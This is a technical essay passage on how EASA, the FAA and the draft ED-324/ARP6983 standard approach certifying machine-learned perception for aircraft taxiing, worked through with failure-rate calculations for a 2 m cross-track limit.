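Issue 2 starts from conventional practice, in which software reliability is "not quantified per se". But when the safety assessment of a learned component has to be quantitative, EASA requires the applicant to list the ways the component can fail and choose performance metrics that give a conservative estimate of how often each failure occurs.

The average error is therefore not enough. For a taxiing network, a relevant failure might be an estimate that is wrong by more than half a metre for over a second without any warning. A network with a mean error of 0.3 m could fail this way every minute or never.

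EASA's main technical expectations could apply to taxiing as follows:

| Topic | What EASA expects | Possible evidence for taxiing |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Conservative failure probabilities | Share of taxi runs with a lasting half-metre error |
| Generalisation | A quantified gap between results on training data and on new data, with a margin to allow for it | Tests at airports absent from training |
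| Robustness | Adequate performance despite small disturbances and adverse conditions | Tests with blur, glare and a slightly tilted camera |
| Operating conditions | Detection of inputs outside the design domain, and a safe response | A stop when fog rolls in, if the domain excludes fog |
| Uncertainty | A list of its sources, each classified as epistemic or aleatory | Too few dusk images (epistemic), lens noise (aleatory) |
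| Service | Continued risk assessment with operating data | Logged errors compared with predicted ones |

Under EASA's approach, applicants reduce epistemic uncertainty through *learning assurance*, planned work to find and correct errors in the data and the training. They must also assess how aleatory uncertainty affects the system and, where the safety assessment is quantitative, account for those effects in the numbers.

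This division is awkward for the Gaussian process, whose main advantage is that its standard deviation grows where data are missing. That growth measures epistemic uncertainty, which EASA wants handled during development, not in the calculation. If the training data contain no fog, the builder should collect foggy images or exclude fog from the design domain. A wider error distribution in fog would not replace either step.

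The Gaussian process has a clearer role in monitoring. EASA notes that learned components may be able to estimate the uncertainty of their own outputs, and that monitors using these estimates can contribute to the safety case. It also recognises that checking whether an image lies within the design domain is much harder than checking a few sensor readings. An alarm based on the predicted standard deviation, like the one Asaadi and colleagues tried in 2019, is one candidate for the image check.

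For now, EASA will accept learned components only up to development assurance level C, which excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. It also doesn't let builders assign a lower level to parts of the learned component. In a footnote, it concedes that relating probabilities from machine learning to safety analyses is difficult.

### Putting a number on generalisation

EASA suggests that applicants may derive failure probabilities from the *out-of-sample error*, which is the error rate to expect on new inputs. The applicant knows the error rate on the training images and needs a limit on how much worse the network can be on others. If a network has |*H*| possible settings of its weights and *n* independent training images, a standard result from learning theory gives, with confidence 1 − *δ*,

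*E*_out ≤ *E*_in + √[(ln |*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)) / (2*n*)],

where *E*_in is the share of training images that the network gets wrong and *E*_out is the share it would get wrong in operation.

The 2019 taxiing network has more than two million parameters. If each uses 32 bits, ln |*H*| is about 44 million. Limiting the gap to one percentage point would then require about 220 billion images, or 700 years of taxiing at ten frames a second. This kind of guarantee is useless for a network that large, although learning theorists have derived tighter ones.

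Testing on separate images avoids most of the problem. The network's weights are fixed before the test begins, so the term ln |*H*| disappears, and 15,000 independent images are enough to give the same one-point margin at 95% confidence. But one percentage point is still a large margin for a safety requirement, and the difficulty now lies in choosing test images that represent operating conditions.

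According to EASA (2026), the European research project MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) aimed to find concrete ways to meet the objectives for learning assurance. It addressed practical methods and tools for assessing how well models generalise, whether data are complete and representative, and how robust models are. An applicant can use such methods to compare a set of runway images with the design domain, but someone still has to decide how close the match must be for a given level of risk.

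### The joint standard

EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing a common standard, known as ED-324 and ARP6983 respectively. If both authorities recognise it, it could do for learned components what DO-178C does for ordinary software.

SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) was a draft when the committee described it to the FAA. The first version covers only models that are trained on examples with known answers and then frozen. It goes no higher than level C, so a builder whose hazard assessment leads to level A or B cannot use it. It also excludes cybersecurity and human factors.

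The process treats the trained model and the data processing around it as one unit, the *machine learning constituent*. Engineers derive its requirements from the aircraft system, specify and collect the data, train the model, and check it against the requirements. They then implement the model in software or hardware under the existing standards. The process is drawn as a W because each half runs from requirements to verification.

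Between the two halves, engineers have to show that the installed model behaves like the one they trained. For example, a taxiing network might use 32-bit numbers during training and 8-bit numbers on the aircraft's computer. This change could shift some estimates by a few centimetres, so test results for the original network don't automatically apply to the installed one.

The committee's slides describe a deployed model as either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. They also equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and "error acceptance". These statements are compatible only if somebody first sets a limit on errors. A network with half-metre errors in 0.1% of frames is correct if its requirement allows 0.5%, but incorrect if it allows only 0.01%. The draft leaves such limits to the system's designers.

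The standard, ED-324, has missed its target date. In August 2025 the committee writing it, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, was still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The companion documents with use cases and supporting information are due in mid-2027, so early applicants may have to work without official examples.

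### Case by case in the United States

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, begins with the existing regulations, which require equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. The FAA expects these regulations to be adequate for frozen models, but it lacks an accepted way to show compliance because engineers cannot trace a network's weights to higher-level requirements.

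The FAA therefore negotiates methods with the applicant for each project and records what they agree in *issue papers*. It wants to start with low-risk functions and use the experience to write general guidance later. The roadmap scheduled drafts of two policy documents for late 2024 and position papers on specific uses for early 2026, but gave no date for advisory circulars, the FAA's usual form of general guidance. The FAA thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical functions might be possible in three to five years.

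The required rigour also depends on the aircraft. The FAA considers that level D may be appropriate on a small uncrewed aircraft, even for a system that could cause a loss of control. The same taxiing network might therefore need level D on a small drone and level A on an airliner.

One issue paper already covers a neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describes how Collins obtained the issue paper for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins submitted the network's design and intended conditions of use, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA accepted this approach at level D.

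The precedent is less helpful for a runway camera. The altitude network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can use that algorithm to check the network's output for any set of inputs. No such algorithm exists for finding the cross-track error in an image.

The FAA also separates *learned* AI, which stays fixed in operation, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing. Each new version of a learned system needs its own safety assurance, and the FAA considers learning systems a research topic. The distinction affects dynamic assurance cases. The 2020 taxiing model updates its estimate of the aircraft's position with every image, but its probability tables stay fixed, so it would probably count as learned. A Gaussian process that added new sensor errors to its data during operation would probably count as learning, even with a frozen perception network. A builder could avoid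 that classification by refitting the error model between missions and treating the result as a new version.

One of the roadmap's research questions on runtime assurance is why a backup system that can guarantee safe performance is not the primary system. For taxiing, a builder could answer that the backup can only brake, so it cannot get the aircraft to the runway. The question is harder to answer if the backup steers by an accurate GPS position.

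Research for the FAA has not yet closed the gap. The final report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), calls for AI-specific standards and certification processes and for better ways to manage the uncertainties in learned models.

### Following the 2 m limit through an approval

To support an approval with the probability that the aircraft's cross-track error stays under 2 m, a builder starts with a hazard assessment. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports one for a hypothetical aircraft whose networks estimate cross-track position and heading after touchdown. The FAA sponsored the study, but the study does not represent FAA policy. The assessment classifies both loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic, so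 the system needs level A, which neither EASA's current limit nor the draft joint standard allows.

Slow taxiing may be less dangerous. Say that the authority classifies an excursion as major, which allows about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Crossing the 2 m limit is not yet an excursion, so the builder needs a link between the two. Let *R* be the allowed excursion rate, *s* the share of it reserved for perception errors, *c* the chance that a crossing becomes an excursion, and *m* the number of taxi runs per flight hour. The allowed probability of a crossing due to perception, per taxi run, is

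*q* = *Rs*/(*cm*).

If perception gets a tenth of the allowance, one crossing in 100 leads to an excursion, and there are two taxi runs per flight hour, then *q* is 10⁻⁵ × 0.1/(0.01 × 2), or 5 × 10⁻⁵. Leaving other causes aside, the aircraft must then stay within 2 m on 99.995% of taxi runs. The figure of about 95% from the 2020 experiment can't be compared with this requirement, because it describes the aircraft's position at one moment, not over a whole run.

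The next step is to write requirements for the network. Paul and colleagues required it to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline, and required its training data to include all known variations, other than deliberate attacks, that can affect the output. Neither requirement limits the error in the angle, so a network that was always wrong by ten degrees would arguably satisfy the first.

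A quantified requirement might allow an error of at least half a metre that lasts more than a second in at most one taxi run in 20,000, which is the same 5 × 10⁻⁵. Both limits would come from a closed-loop analysis showing that smaller or shorter errors cannot push the aircraft past 2 m. If an independent monitor catches 99% of these errors in time, the network may produce one in at most every 200 runs.

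The monitor greatly reduces the testing needed. At 95% confidence, showing a lasting-error rate of one in 200 takes 600 independent runs without such an error, while showing a rate of one in 20,000 takes 60,000. But the builder must also show that the monitor catches 99% of lasting errors, including cases in which one cause affects both the perception system and the monitor. Paul and colleagues use three cameras, each with its own network, and require an alert when all three outputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If glare pushes two of the outputs to the same wrong position, the three don't all disagree, so this rule produces no alert.

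The choice of test metric also matters. Paul and colleagues used a small existing network, trained on about 179,000 simulated runway images and tested on 26,000 others. The reported loss, which combines the squared errors in position and heading, was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions and 15.7 at night. If the loss is a sum in squared metres and squared degrees, 15.7 could mean typical errors of 3 m and 2.6 degrees, or of 0.5 m and 3.9 degrees. A typical error of 3 m would rule the network out for a 2 m limit, but 0.5 m might be acceptable, so the combined loss can't verify that requirement.

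Once the aircraft is in service, the builder can compare the predicted rate with the number of crossings that occur. At 5 × 10⁻⁵ per run, 100,000 taxi runs should include about five crossings caused by perception. Twelve would make the predicted rate hard to believe, because if it were correct, there would be 12 or more only about 0.5% of the time. Counting these crossings requires an accurate aircraft position from another source, and someone has to separate the crossings caused by perception errors from those caused by gusts or slippery pavement.

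The authorities accept the general idea at each stage but leave important choices open:

| Stage | Where the number counts | What no accepted rule settles |
|---|---|---|
| System safety assessment | As a conservative estimate of a failure's probability, in EASA's guidance | How to justify the link from a 2 m crossing to an excursion |
| Component requirement | As a performance limit for the network | Which closed-loop analysis may convert metres of aircraft movement into sensor error |
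| Verification | As a test result on separate, representative data | How well calibrated an error model must be, and how to count correlated frames |
| Live monitoring | As an input to a monitor or an alert | The probability at which the aircraft must slow down or stop |
| Service record | As a prediction to check against operating data | How much a prediction may drift before the approval needs review |

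A Gaussian process could contribute to every row, but its output would not count as a test result by itself. If the two-deviation band were too narrow, as in 2019, an applicant could widen it, add a margin or argue that the difference is harmless, but would have to persuade the authority in each case. The underlying problem, which Paul and colleagues list among their open questions, is how to quantify a learned model's failure probability as engineers do for a traditional sensor, so that they can write requirements to deal with its failures.

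### Assurance by process or by measurement

One argument for relying on the development process is that airliners have flown for decades on software whose failure rate nobody measured. A good process can also find mistakes that a test would miss. Suppose a builder's image collection contains no runway intersections, and the builder sets aside a tenth of it for testing. The network may score well because the test images have the same gap as the training images. A reviewer who compares the collection with the written design domain can find the gap before any aircraft reaches an intersection.

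Process is also the only evidence available when the required failure rate is too low to verify by testing. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, any estimate for a vision network would depend mostly on assumptions about independence and the tails of the error distribution.

But the record of ordinary software doesn't transfer easily to learned systems, which lack its traceability. No long service history shows that a network developed with level C rigour causes major failures as rarely as level C software does. A team can document every image, follow every step of the process and still produce a network that is not accurate enough at dusk.

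Two networks from the same development process can differ tenfold in their error rates, so designers have to measure the finished networks to know which one to install. They also need these measurements to design the rest of the aircraft. For example, they can't decide how good a monitor must be without an estimate of how often the network fails.

Quantified evidence is most practical at levels C and D, where both authorities want to gain experience and will accept functions first. The usual objection, that safety-critical failure rates are too low to measure, is weakest at these levels. By the 3/*n* rule, level D requires only 3,000 hours without a failure. Level C requires 300,000, but a good monitor can reduce what the network has to demonstrate.

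A better objection is that a precise number can hide a poor choice of data. An error rate of one in 20,000 runs applies to a particular mixture of airports, weather and light, and process evidence is needed to show that the mixture matches operating conditions. Conversely, a process that ends with verification needs a numerical pass mark. I think the two sides disagree less about whether to use numbers than about which evidence should count more when the numbers and the process evidence conflict.

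Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's approach as top-down, setting general objectives before the first approvals, and the FAA's as bottom-up, developing general rules from individual projects. The FAA worries that the draft joint standard emphasises the development process over the evaluation of the deployed model. EASA worries mainly about whether the standard will be ready in time for its own rulemaking.

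In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed six characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence:

| Characteristic | Question for a taxiing network |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do its outputs match the known positions in the data? |
| Behaviour | What does it do inside and outside its design domain? |
| Expected error | How large will its errors be in use? |
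| Level of confidence | How sure can we be, statistically, that an estimate is good? |
| Sensitivity | How far does the estimate move if the image changes slightly? |
| Data completeness | Do the data cover all valid inputs? |

The error distribution that Asaadi and colleagues proposed in 2019 is a natural way to answer the questions about expected error and confidence. The terms are easy to confuse, however, because what the FAA calls precision is close to what the 2019 paper calls accuracy.

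The two authorities differ, but what they ask for overlaps. EASA also asks for error rates, robustness tests and margins for new data, and the FAA's list includes the completeness of the data. Bezzecchi and colleagues write as manufacturers who want to do the work once, and they warn that separate demands could make some applications too expensive to certify. They advise builders to design learned components that can meet the stricter authority's demands on each point until the authorities agree. For the 2 m limit, the builder would need to document how it chose the runway images and measure the error rate of the network installed on the aircraft.
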